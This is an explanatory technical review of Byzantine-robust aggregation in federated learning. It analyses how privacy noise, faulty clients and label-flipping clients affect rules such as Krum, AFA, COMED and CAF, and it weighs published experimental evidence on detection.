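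The first task was diabetes prediction with ten clients. With no bad clients, AFA and COMED were more sensitive to privacy noise than plain averaging and Multi-Krum. With bad clients, plain averaging diverged and Multi-Krum did best. AFA found and blocked the bad clients, but Grama and colleagues noted that it may also block benign ones unless someone tunes its settings. The paper's set-up lists one faulty and two malicious clients, but its results describe one of each.

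The second task was to predict heart disease from 207 training records, split equally among five clients, one of them faulty and one malicious. Plain averaging and Multi-Krum failed to learn an accurate model, while AFA and COMED reached an error of about 9%. AFA blocked the faulty client, the malicious client and one of the three benign clients. Blocking the benign client did not affect the final model's convergence, but that hospital no longer contributed to the model.

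The cause of that mistake is uncertain. Each client had only about 41 records, so honest models would have differed noticeably even without noise. The network was also small, and each client released only about 100 of its roughly 1,000 parameters. With so few values, the length of the Laplace noise vector varies by about 11% between clients, compared with the 0.1% typical of Gaussian noise on half a million parameters, so one honest client's noise can be unusually long by chance.

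Grama and colleagues also tried *k-anonymity*, which alters the data rather than the parameters. It makes identifying details such as age less specific until at least $k$ patients, here four, share each combination. With k-anonymity applied to the heart data and bad clients present, no aggregation method produced an accurate model, even though AFA blocked the bad clients in rounds 5 and 21.

### Telling privacy noise from a fault

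In large models, noise added for privacy can break the assumption that honest clients resemble one another. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this effect for aggregation rules such as Krum. The length of the noise in an honest gradient is proportional to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters, and inversely proportional to the batch size. To keep the rules' guarantees, either the batch size must grow with $\sqrt d$ or the tolerable share of bad clients must shrink as $\sqrt d$ grows.

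When 10 of 30 clients are bad, Krum's proof requires the true gradient to be about 24 times as long as the typical error. By their noise formula, with a budget of 1 per step and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, each client training the 535,818-parameter network would need batches of about 170,000 examples to meet this condition, more than the 60,000 in the whole MNIST training set. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training with smaller batches may still work, but Krum's proof would not cover it.

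Privacy noise can make a bad client look better than the honest ones. Suppose 29 honest clients each add noise of length $N$, much larger than their natural differences, and one bad client adds none. The honest models are about $\sqrt2N$ apart, but the bad model is only about $N$ from each of them. With $f = 10$, Krum gives the bad client a score of about $18N^2$ and each honest client about $35N^2$, and chooses the bad client's model because its score is lower. Krum still chooses that model if the bad client shifts it by any distance less than $N$.

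*FedSharp* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks without a central server, where clients exchange models over noisy links and the noise builds up with every exchange. An attacker that sends the mean of the honest models sends a less noisy model than any honest client does, so a rule that selects the model with the lowest loss tends to select the attacker's.

In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that noisy honest updates overlap with bad ones, which they call *geometric indistinguishability*, but they did not measure the overlap directly. Ten clients with IID data learned to recognise attacks in network traffic, and the server combined their updates with a coordinate-wise median. Some clients flipped labels or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.

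Tory and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed attacks and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score was 0.95 without privacy noise and 0.007 with a privacy budget of 1. Most of this drop came from poor settings, since lowering the learning rate to suit the noise raised the score to 0.74. In this experiment, privacy noise did more harm than the bad clients. Detection of shellcode, a rare attack type, stayed at about 52% with or without bad clients and recovered when the budget was 3.

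One remedy is to add the privacy noise later. In *Giskard* (2026), clients jointly compute an approximate coordinate-wise median under a cryptographic protocol that keeps their individual updates secret, and they add the noise to the median calculation instead of to each update. The experiments compared this with adding noise to each update before a robust rule combines them. They used 11,850 clients, 24% of them malicious, learning to read handwritten characters. Under an attack called Fall of Empires, with a privacy budget of 100, *Giskard* reached an accuracy of 63.1%, while adding the noise first gave 16.0% with a rule called CAF and 10% with the median. Under a simpler attack that reverses the direction of updates, the gap was about 56 percentage points with a budget of 10 but only 3 with a budget of 100, where there is less noise.

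*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents CAF, which is designed for noisy updates. The server looks for a shared direction in the clients' updates by finding the one along which they vary most. It reduces each client's weight according to how far its update lies from the average in that direction, then repeats the process. It keeps the weighted average from the pass in which the variance along the direction it found was smallest.

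Bad clients can stand out because privacy noise has no preferred direction. The noise vectors of 20 honest clients are almost at right angles to one another, so their total variance of $\sigma^2d$ splits evenly among about 20 directions. Bad clients that agree on a shift put all of their variance into one direction. If ten of 30 clients send the same shifted model, that direction has the largest variance once the shift is longer than about 0.4 times the length of an honest client's noise vector. A lone bad client has to shift its model by the full length of that vector to have the same effect.

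In one test, Allouah and colleagues trained a network with 431,080 parameters on MNIST, with a privacy budget of 13.7 and 5 of 15 clients flipping labels. CAF reached an accuracy of about 90%, almost the same as training without bad clients. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median barely passed 50% at best.

*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise can also hamper attackers. When attackers are present, a little noise widens the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Once there is enough noise to keep the attackers from telling whether a particular record is in the training data, more noise narrows the gap.

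A server that knows how much noise to expect can test for it. In the method that Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*, every honest client adds noise with the same known $\sigma$ and uses small batches, so that the noise dominates its update. The server rejects any update whose squared length is outside

$$\sigma^2 d \pm 3\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}.$$

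It then checks whether the individual numbers in the update follow the expected Gaussian distribution. For the 535,818-parameter network, the length test alone would usually catch a faulty client whose extra noise had a standard deviation above about 8% of $\sigma$. The length test also catches clients that leave out the noise.

The test needs a common noise level. If clients choose their own privacy budgets, a faulty client may send the same kind of noise as an honest client with strict privacy settings, and the server can't tell them apart from a single update. *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) handles varying budgets by having the server estimate the amount of noise in each update, but the estimate doesn't show whether a fault or a privacy setting caused the noise.

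The length test also cannot catch a client that trains on wrong labels and then adds the right amount of noise. Xiang and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the server compares each update with a gradient it computes from a few correctly labelled examples of its own.

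## Why do models trained on wrong labels resemble healthy ones?

Unlike a faulty client, a malicious client alters nothing after training. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) define such clients in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* as having wrong labels but "exactly follow[ing] the algorithmic protocol". Several features of federated training therefore keep their models close to healthy ones. However, wrong labels also push these models away from healthy ones, because they contradict what the global model has already learned, and this contradiction grows as the global model improves.

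### Every client starts from the same model

Clients change the global model only a little in each round, so their models stay similar even when their updates point in opposite directions. Suppose the global model $w$ has length 20, and two clients make the updates $u$ and $-u$, which have length 1 and are at right angles to $w$. The cosine similarity of the two models is

$$\frac{(w+u)\cdot(w-u)}{\lVert w+u\rVert\,\lVert w-u\rVert} = \frac{400-1}{400+1} \approx 0.995.$$

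When two models have the same length $R$ and are a distance $D$ apart, their cosine similarity is exactly $1 - D^2/2R^2$. Whole models have nearly the same length, so their cosine similarity measures little more than Euclidean distance and loses the useful information about direction. Suppose the global model $w$ has length 20, and the average client moves it by 1 in some direction at right angles to $w$. A healthy client with a lot of data moves it by 3 in the same direction, and a malicious client moves it by 1 in the opposite direction. Both end up 2 away from the average model, and their cosine similarities to it are 0.9951 and 0.9950. If the server compares updates instead, their similarities to the average update are 1 and −1.

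AFA, the rule of Muñoz-González and colleagues, has this weakness because it computes cosine similarity on whole parameters. However, its threshold depends on the spread of the similarities, so if the healthy clients agree closely, a difference in the third decimal place can be enough to remove a client. With a fixed threshold of, say, 0.9, a server would never reject a client that had trained normally.

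The shared starting point also limits the Euclidean distance between clients' models. If two clients each move the model a distance of 1, their models can be at most 2 apart, whatever their labels. Two healthy models that started from separate random parameters, with parameter vectors of length 20, would be nearly at right angles and about 28 apart.

### Training limits how far a client can move

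A client's update is the sum of its gradient steps. If it takes $S$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and the gradients are $g_1, \dots, g_S$, then

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert = \eta\,\Big\lVert \sum_{s=1}^{S} g_s \Big\rVert \le \eta \sum_{s=1}^{S} \lVert g_s\rVert.$$

A malicious client uses the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps as a healthy client with the same amount of data, so wrong labels can change only the gradients.

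Sturluson and colleagues had every client train for 5 epochs, or passes over its data, with a learning rate of 0.05. An even split of MNIST gives each of the 30 clients 2,000 images. If the batches contain 200 images, a client takes 50 steps, so the length of its update is at most 2.5 times the average length of its gradients. Their noise vector has a length of about 3,270. A malicious client would need gradients with an average length of about 1,300 to produce an update that long, and the gradients of a small classifier are rarely more than a few units long.

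Peng and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for softmax regression, which is a classifier with a single layer. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and the average healthy gradient. If the inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are, and there are $C$ classes, then

$$A \le 2\sqrt{C}\,\max_k \lVert\bar a_k\rVert,$$

where $\bar a_k$ is the average input of client $k$. The labels do not appear in the bound, so it holds however many of them are wrong. Their bound on the distance between a *healthy* client's gradient and the healthy average has the same form, which means that the theory allows an unusual healthy client to be as far out as a malicious one. They also trained small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the proof does not apply, and found that the malicious gradients stayed within a limited distance there too. With very uneven data, healthy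 clients were almost as far from the average as the malicious one.

This explains why malicious clients don't stand out as noisy ones do. But limiting an update's length doesn't limit its direction, so an update of ordinary length can still do harm if it points the wrong way.

### Flipping one class changes few parameters directly

The label enters training at the last layer, and the gradient there has a simple form. In the MNIST network with layers of 784, 512, 256 and 10 units, the last layer receives 256 numbers $h$, called features, and computes one score for each digit:

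$$z_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i.$$

The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image labelled $c$, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $c$:

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Let $y_i$ be 1 for the labelled digit and 0 for the others. Differentiating the loss with respect to the score $z_i$ gives $p_i - y_i$, the predicted probability minus the label. By the chain rule, the gradients for the weights and the bias of digit $i$ are

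$$\nabla_{w_i}\ell = (p_i - y_i)\,h, \qquad \nabla_{b_i}\ell = p_i - y_i.$$

Suppose a malicious client relabels an image of a 7 as a 1. In the first training step, the image, the features and the predicted probabilities are the same as with the correct label. Only $y_7$ and $y_1$ change, so the gradient for the weights of digit 7 increases by $h$, the gradient for the weights of digit 1 decreases by $h$, and the gradients for the other eight rows of the last layer stay the same. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the row for 1 shifts towards the features of a 7 and the row for 7 away from them. Each row has 256 weights and a bias, so the flip directly changes 514 of the network's 535,818 parameters, or about 0.1%.

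The effect spreads beyond those two rows. Training also passes an error signal back to the earlier layers, which is $\sum_i (p_i - y_i)w_i$ when it reaches the features. The flip changes this signal by $w_7 - w_1$, and that change can alter any of the 533,248 parameters in the first two layers. After the first step, the model's predictions also differ from a healthy model's, so the remaining rows of the last layer start to differ too.

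Still, comparing all the parameters makes the strongest evidence, the change in the two rows, hard to see. Suppose two healthy models are 2 apart, their differences are spread evenly over all the parameters, and flipping shifts the two rows by an extra 0.5. The distance between the malicious model and a healthy one is then $\sqrt{2^2+0.5^2}\approx 2.06$, only 3% more than between two healthy models. If the distances between healthy clients range from 1.5 to 3, this increase would not stand out. In the two rows alone, the healthy models are only about 0.06 apart, so a shift of 0.5 is about eight times as large.

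Real differences between healthy clients are spread less evenly across layers. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, trained ten copies of a four-layer network on MNIST, giving each a different mix of digits and never combining them. The copies differed most in their last layers and less in the layers nearest the input. Labels have their clearest effect on the last layer, whether they are false or just an honest client's unusual mix.

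In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) tested dilution directly. One client trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on its CIFAR-10 images, once with correct labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs. They divided the parameter change from each run by the learning rate and compared the two results.

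| Part of the update | Length with correct labels | Length with flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Last layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Rows for cat and dog | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other rows of the last layer | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The angle of 0.41° probably exaggerates the dilution. A typical entry in the whole update is about 100 times as large as a typical entry in the last layer, which has 5,130 parameters. Ordinary weights are unlikely to differ that much. One possible cause is that the whole update included the running statistics of the network's normalisation layers, such as counts of the batches processed. Both runs would change these by nearly the same amount, which would hide differences in the actual weights.

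Even an angle of 0.41° between vectors this long corresponds to a distance of about 2,500, while the two versions of the last layer are only about 100 apart. Most of the absolute difference between the two updates therefore lies outside the last layer. This difference goes unnoticed because the part the updates share is much larger.

Jebreel and colleagues' other experiments, which compared many clients at once, suggest that network size matters. They plotted the clients' updates along the two directions in which the updates varied most. With a network of about 22,000 parameters and IID data from MNIST, 30 malicious updates out of 100 were easy to separate from the healthy ones, even in a plot of all the parameters. With ResNet-18 and IID data from CIFAR-10, 6 malicious updates out of 20 mixed with the healthy ones in the plot of whole updates, but separated when the plot used only the last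 layer. The two experiments also used different images, so size may not be the only reason. They add that the early layers of a network mostly extract features common to all classes, and that many parameters in large networks are redundant. Defences that use only the most informative parameters build on this result.

How much an attack is diluted depends on which labels it changes. The attack in *FedRAD* sets every label to 0, which mislabels nine digits instead of one and affects all ten rows of the last layer. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) make a similar distinction in *FedTrident*, a defence for cars that learn to recognise road conditions. They argue that an attacker who relabels only "uneven" roads as "smooth" can pass more easily for an honest client with unusual data, while general damage to the model is often conspicuous. By this reasoning, the attack in *FedRAD* is one of the less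 subtle forms of label flipping.

### Malicious clients resemble one another

Malicious clients that flip labels in the same way train their models on the same errors, so their updates tend to be alike. Jebreel and colleagues found that the malicious updates usually formed a denser cluster than the healthy ones. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually similar, but Krum favors updates that are close to others.

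In an extreme case, 20 healthy models are all 2 apart, and 10 malicious models are identical to one another and a distance $D$ from every healthy model. With $f = 10$, a healthy client's Krum score is again 72. The 18 neighbours that Krum counts for a malicious client are the 9 other malicious clients, at distance 0, and 9 healthy ones, so its score is $9D^2$. This is lower than 72 whenever $D$ is less than $\sqrt8\approx 2.83$. Krum will therefore choose a malicious model even if the malicious models are up to about 40% further from the healthy models than the healthy models are from one another.

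Something like this may have happened in the AFA experiments. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained on MNIST with ten clients, three of which set all their labels to 0. Multi-Krum, which selects models for closeness, had an average error of 78.98%, compared with 8.48% for plain averaging, which has no defence. Multi-Krum evidently kept malicious models and discarded healthy ones.

With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, Multi-Krum's error was 4.62%, about the same as without an attack. Mutual similarity does not explain the contrast, because it gives malicious models nearly the same advantage with ten clients as with 100. By the same calculation, they could be up to 2.58 away with ten clients and 2.64 away with 100.

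The amount of local training may explain it. Each client had 5,000 images and took about 250 steps per round when there were ten clients, but had 500 images and took about 30 steps when there were 100. Learning to label every image 0 is very easy. Once a malicious client's model does so, its errors almost vanish and its parameters stop changing, while the healthy models keep adjusting to their own images and drift apart. More steps would therefore spread out the healthy models and leave the malicious ones close together. This is a conjecture, since Multi-Krum's error rates do not measure the distances between the models.

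### Wrong labels cause larger errors as the model improves

However, the formula $p_i - y_i$ also suggests that wrong labels make more difference once a model is trained. An untrained model gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so its error is equally large whichever label the image has. A trained model gives the true digit a high probability, so a correct label produces almost no error and a wrong one produces an error near the maximum of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

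The table shows the length of the error vector $p-y$ for one image, assuming that the other nine digits share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability the model gives to the true digit | Error with the correct label | Error with a wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 1.41 | 133 |

Research on single models trained with some mislabelled examples supports this pattern. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves, for a linear model, that the gradients of correctly labelled examples shrink early in training. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) describes the same process in deep networks, where the correct labels dominate the gradient at first and the wrong ones dominate later. In an experiment from *Can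 Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. The mislabelled examples contributed nearly as much gradient as the correctly labelled ones, although there were only one-ninth as many of them.

A malicious client that has flipped all its labels has only large errors, so its first steps in a late round should be much longer than a healthy client's. Jebreel and colleagues similarly found that, in federated training, the gradients for the two classes involved in a flip stayed larger than those for the other classes throughout. AFA's results on MNIST are also consistent with this. AFA eventually blocked every client that set its labels to 0, but with ten clients this took 13.7 rounds on average, compared with 5 for clients that sent noise. The malicious clients must therefore have passed the similarity test in some rounds before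 AFA blocked them.

Comparing whole models can also expose flipped labels. In the *AntiFLipper* experiments, 8 of 20 clients swapped all their labels in pairs, calling a 0 a 1 and a 1 a 0, and so on. On IID CIFAR-10 data, Multi-Krum identified all 8 by comparing complete ResNet-18 updates, though it also rejected 17% of the honest clients. With moderately uneven data, it found only 75% of the clients with flipped labels.

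In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) rejected 95.82% of malicious updates on MNIST with $\alpha = 0.5$. Their server measured the direction and length of each update and also how the update changed accuracy on 1,000 labelled images, so the result does not show how well the parameters would have detected malicious updates alone.

The table assumes that the global model learns the correct labels, but malicious clients interfere with that if the server includes them in the average, which limits how much the errors can grow. Suppose a third of all images of a 7 are labeled 1. A model that fits these labels as well as it can gives each 7 a probability of 2/3 of being a 7 and 1/3 of being a 1. The errors are then about 0.47 for a correct label and 0.94 for a wrong one, a ratio of only 2.

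If the server averages the updates of 20 healthy and 10 malicious clients equally and the global model has stopped changing, the updates must add up to zero. The average malicious update is then twice as long as the average healthy one and points the opposite way. Length alone would be weak evidence of malice, because a healthy client with more data could easily send an update twice as long as the others. Direction would be strong evidence, but only if the server compared updates instead of whole models. If a defence removes the malicious clients early on, the healthy clients' errors keep shrinking and the malicious clients become easier to detect each round. Any malicious clients that the defence misses early on help prevent this, so they remain harder to detect.

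A client's errors also shrink during training, because its local model learns the wrong labels. The server receives only the total change at the end of the round. If the wrong labels are easy to learn, as when they are all 0, training may consist of a few large steps followed by many tiny ones, and the total change may not be unusual.

An attacker can also flip fewer labels. In the *AntiFLipper* experiments on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data with 40% malicious clients, the method took an average of 15 rounds to exclude attackers that flipped all their labels and 39 rounds to exclude those that flipped a quarter. But the weaker attack did little damage. Plain averaging reached 73.6% accuracy against it, compared with 44.2% against the full attack.

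Late in training, the direction of updates also becomes less reliable. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that healthy updates eventually become random noise around zero, so their average has almost no length and no stable direction. About half the healthy clients then have a negative cosine similarity to that average. A server may do better at that stage to look for unusually long updates, because a malicious client that still has large errors will move further than the healthy ones.

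### Similar values do not make two models close

Sturluson and colleagues explain the difficulty of detection partly by saying that the weights of malicious clients are "similarly distributed" to those of healthy ones. This most naturally means that a histogram of all the weights in a malicious model looks like a histogram of those in a healthy one. Similarity measures, however, compare each parameter in one model with the parameter in the same position in the other.

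Shuffling the parameters of a healthy model into random positions leaves their histogram unchanged. But if the parameters average about zero and the model has norm 20, the cosine similarity between the shuffled and original models is close to 0, and the distance between them is about $\sqrt2\times20\approx28$. Krum and AFA would both treat the shuffled model as an extreme outlier. Similarly, if the values in an update are spread symmetrically around zero, the update and its negative have the same histogram but a cosine similarity of −1.

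Models whose parameters are close position by position have similar histograms, although the reverse need not hold. If two models with 535,818 parameters are a Euclidean distance of 2 apart, a typical parameter differs by about 0.003 between them, which is small compared with its typical size of about 0.027. Similar histograms are therefore expected when clients start from the same model and train for a limited number of steps. Malicious clients pass a similarity check if their parameters are close to the healthy ones position by position and the healthy clients differ enough among themselves to hide the remaining gap, not because their histograms are similar.

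Wang, Wang and colleagues' (2025) defence *FedCmp* is designed to detect malicious clients whose individual values are ordinary but whose pattern across parameters is not. For each of many parameters near the output, the server sorts all the clients' values into two groups and gives a vote to each client in one of them. Healthy clients land in different groups from one parameter to the next, so their votes even out. Malicious clients may send an ordinary value every time but keep landing in the same group together, which gives them an unusual number of votes. Wang and colleagues designed the method for attackers who craft their updates to resemble healthy ones, which can defeat defences that look for outliers. They tested it on five attacks that manipulate the updates directly. Their reasoning assumes that malicious updates are not learned from data, so it may not apply to label flipping,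 where they are.

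## Do experiments show that malicious clients are harder to detect?

As evidence that malicious clients are harder to detect than faulty ones, Sturluson and colleagues cite their main results table, which gives the error of the final global model rather than detection rates. COMED's error was much higher with malicious clients than with faulty ones, while the errors of Multi-Krum and AFA were much lower. Muñoz-González and colleagues, and several groups since, counted the bad clients that the server caught. Their counts support the claim when the parameter noise is large, but other tests found weak noise harder to catch than some kinds of bad data.

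### The error rates in the FedRAD experiments

Sturluson and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST with 30 clients for 30 rounds, with five local epochs per round. Ten of the clients were bad in the main tests. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test images that the global model got wrong when the data were IID, as the mean and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds. Most of the rules did far worse on uneven data.

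| Rule | No bad clients | 10 faulty | 10 malicious | 5 faulty and 5 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 5.24 ± 0.07 | 90.03 ± 0.96 | 17.33 ± 3.64 | 89.64 ± 0.55 |
| COMED | 5.30 ± 0.08 | 5.39 ± 0.14 | 25.11 ± 1.39 | 8.00 ± 0.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 5.68 ± 0.16 | 89.66 ± 0.63 | 31.15 ± 25.15 | 89.60 ± 0.36 |
| AFA | 5.28 ± 0.17 | 70.97 ± 32.56 | 17.68 ± 4.46 | 67.62 ± 6.64 |

COMED's results fit the claim that malicious clients are harder to detect. Ten faulty clients hardly changed its error, while ten malicious clients raised it to 25%. Multi-Krum and AFA instead had higher error with faulty clients than with malicious ones. Guessing among ten digits gives an error of about 90%, so Multi-Krum learned nothing with faulty clients, and AFA learned little on average.

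AFA's error varied widely between runs, with a mean of 71% and a standard deviation of 33 points. One run with an error of about 6% and four with errors of about 87% would produce these figures, so AFA may have kept the noise out once and failed four times. That would fit the calculation in which AFA only just removes ten noisy clients out of 30, and fails if their datasets differ somewhat in size.

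Sturluson and colleagues also tested FedMGDA+, another rule that scores clients by similarity and can block them permanently. Its error was 89.82% with ten faulty clients and 90.20% with ten malicious ones, but the failures were different. The MNIST test set contains 980 zeros, so a model that calls every image a zero has an error of exactly 90.20%. FedMGDA+ had this error in all five runs with malicious clients, so the attackers got exactly the model they were training for. Plain averaging, which included all ten attackers, had an error of only 17%. FedMGDA+ must have given the attackers more than their share of influence, probably by blocking or down-weighting healthy clients.

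### Error rate and detection rate

A rule's final error depends on how many bad clients it fails to remove and how much damage each one does, and a noisy client can do far more damage than a malicious one. In the worked example for the 535,818-parameter network, a noise vector has a length of about 3,270 and a healthy model a length of about 20. If a server removes nine of ten noisy clients and averages the other 21 models, the average contains noise of length 3,270 / 21 ≈ 156, nearly eight times the length of a healthy model. A malicious model at a distance of 2 from the healthy ones moves an average of 30 models by less than 0.1.

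The *FedRAD* experiments with a single bad client confirm this. One faulty client ruined the aggregation rules that have no defence, while one malicious client made little difference. A server that caught 90% of the faulty clients and none of the malicious ones would therefore have an error near 90% in the faulty case and near 17% in the malicious case. Judging detection by those errors would lead to the wrong conclusion that malicious clients are easier to detect.

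Konstantin and colleagues published results in which this happens. In one of their tests, four of ten clients misbehaved in any given round with a probability of 75% each, and Multi-Krum always discarded three clients. All four misbehave at once in about a third of the rounds, and then at least one gets through. Multi-Krum caught between 83% and 88% of the bad models whatever the type of misbehaviour, but the final accuracy varied widely:

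| Misbehaviour | Bad models caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the update | 84% | 90.2% |
| Training on damaged images | 83% | 62.1% |
| Reversing the update's direction | 88% | 13.8% |

The type that Multi-Krum caught most often did the most harm, because the few reversed updates that got through were so destructive.

A low error can also hide a successful attack. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker wants the model to fail on inputs with a chosen feature and work normally on all others. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients out of 20. Under one of them, model replacement, the coordinate-wise median reached 84.8% accuracy, about the same as plain averaging without an attack, but the backdoor worked 94.9% of the time.

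For these reasons, researchers who study detection now report it separately from the final model's performance. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) measures detection by the share of all clients that the server classifies correctly, the share of healthy clients it wrongly rejects, and the share of malicious clients it misses. It measures the final model by its accuracy and the attack's success rate. Methods such as COMED, which limit the influence of bad clients without identifying them, are evaluated only on the final model. The share of clients classified correctly can be misleading. In the paper's default setting, 30% of clients are malicious, so a server that accepted every client would classify 70% correctly.

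### Comparing each rule with no defence

Plain averaging rejects no clients, so its error shows how much harm each kind of client does when undetected. Compared with this baseline, the *FedRAD* table looks more favourable to the claim. Faulty clients raised the error of plain averaging by 85 points. COMED prevented nearly all of that increase, and AFA prevented about a fifth. Malicious clients raised the error by 12 points, and no rule in the table prevented any of that increase. AFA's error was within half a point of plain averaging's, as we would expect if AFA had kept nearly every attacker. COMED and Multi-Krum had higher errors than plain averaging, although Multi-Krum's error varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

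The defence COMED did worse than plain averaging, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' argument that the plain mean can resist wrong labels better than robust rules do. If wrong labels can move a client's model only a limited distance, the average is never far off, and a rule that discards information may lose more than it gains.

This comparison is still indirect, because a rule that matches plain averaging's error may have flagged no clients, or may have removed some attackers along with some useful healthy clients.

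### Why Multi-Krum failed against noise

Multi-Krum's failure against faulty clients is the strangest result in the table, because its scores should easily separate them from healthy clients. With $f = 10$, a healthy client's score is about 72 and a noisy client's is about 190 million.

A wrong guess for $f$ does not explain this result. If the server had set $f = 0$, each client's score would have included 28 of the 29 other models. For a healthy client, nine of the 28 would be noisy, so its score would be about 9 × 3,270² ≈ 96 million. For a noisy client, 20 would be healthy and eight noisy. Noisy models are $\sqrt2$ times as far from one another as from healthy ones, so its score would be about (20 + 2 × 8) × 3,270² ≈ 385 million. The noisy clients would still rank last, as they would if the server added up the distances to every other client, which is how Grama and colleagues described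 the method.

With ten noisy clients ranked last, Multi-Krum includes one only if it averages more than 20 models. It also failed in the mixed experiment, with an error of 89.60%. Only five clients were noisy there, so it would have to average more than 25 models to include one. Setting $m$ to 26 or higher would explain both failures, but so would a mistake in the code. Sturluson and colleagues do not report $m$, so the cause is uncertain, but neither explanation depends on noise being hard to detect.

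The results in the AFA paper also support the claim that malicious clients are harder to detect. When three of ten clients sent noise with a standard deviation of 20, Multi-Krum's error on MNIST was 4.01%, against 3.96% with no bad clients. When three clients set all their labels to 0, the error rose to 78.98%. Multi-Krum's results on MNIST therefore support the claim in one paper and contradict it in the other. COMED's results were consistent across the tests by Muñoz-González and colleagues, who used four datasets with 10 and 100 clients. In all eight cases, its error was higher with flipped labels than with noisy parameters.

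Their CIFAR-10 results also show that a high error doesn't necessarily mean a method failed to detect the attackers. With ten clients, Multi-Krum's error was 58% under label flipping, but it was already 53% without any bad clients.

### How often AFA blocked each kind of client

Muñoz-González and colleagues also reported how many bad clients AFA permanently blocked, and how quickly. They split the data equally and at random among 10 or 100 clients, made 30% of the clients bad, and repeated each experiment with ten random splits. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format as MNIST, and Spambase, a set of emails described by the keywords they contain. The table shows the share of bad clients blocked, with the average number of rounds this took in brackets.

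| Dataset | Clients | Noisy parameters | All labels set to 0 | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (13.7) | 100% (5.0) |
| MNIST | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (9.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (6.6) | 100% (5.0) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (7.6) |
| Spambase | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.1) | 100% (7.4) |
| Spambase | 100 | 100% (5.2) | 100% (5.8) | 100% (5.6) |
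| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 90% (8.0) | 20% (32.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (13.1) | 2.7% (84.1) |

AFA blocked every client with noisy parameters, nearly always in five rounds, the fewest possible. It also blocked every malicious client except on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, where it blocked 27 of 30 across the ten splits. Malicious clients took longer to block than noisy ones in six of the eight cases and equally long in the other two.

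The number of rounds before AFA blocks a client roughly shows how often the client passed the similarity test, because each pass delays the block. By AFA's reputation formula, a client that has passed three times and failed ten times has a 95.2% probability of being unreliable, just over the 95% limit. A malicious client on MNIST that AFA blocked after 13 rounds, close to the average of 13.7, had therefore probably passed about three times, and AFA included its model in the average each time it passed. A noisy client that AFA blocked in five rounds had failed every time.

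In the two original papers, AFA's blocking times are the best direct support for the claim that malicious clients are harder to detect, but that support is modest. AFA took longer to block clients that set every label to 0 than to block faulty clients, but it did block them. The comparison also favours the claim, because the faulty clients' noise was so large that any reasonable test would find it. The table also omits healthy clients that AFA blocked by mistake, which are needed to judge a detector.

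The AFA and *FedRAD* papers report very different errors for AFA with malicious clients on IID data. Muñoz-González and colleagues found an error of 2.96% on MNIST with three malicious clients out of ten, while Sturluson and colleagues found 17.68% with ten out of 30. *FedRAD* used a slightly higher share of attackers, a dataset of a different size, and five training epochs per client instead of ten. It also ended training after 30 rounds, so a client that AFA took 14 rounds to block could influence the model for almost half of training. These experiments don't show which of the differences mattered.

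### Noisy images are harder to see than wrong labels

On CIFAR-10, AFA most often missed clients with correct labels and noisy images, and it detected them much less reliably than malicious clients. Such a client could be an honest hospital with a bad camera.

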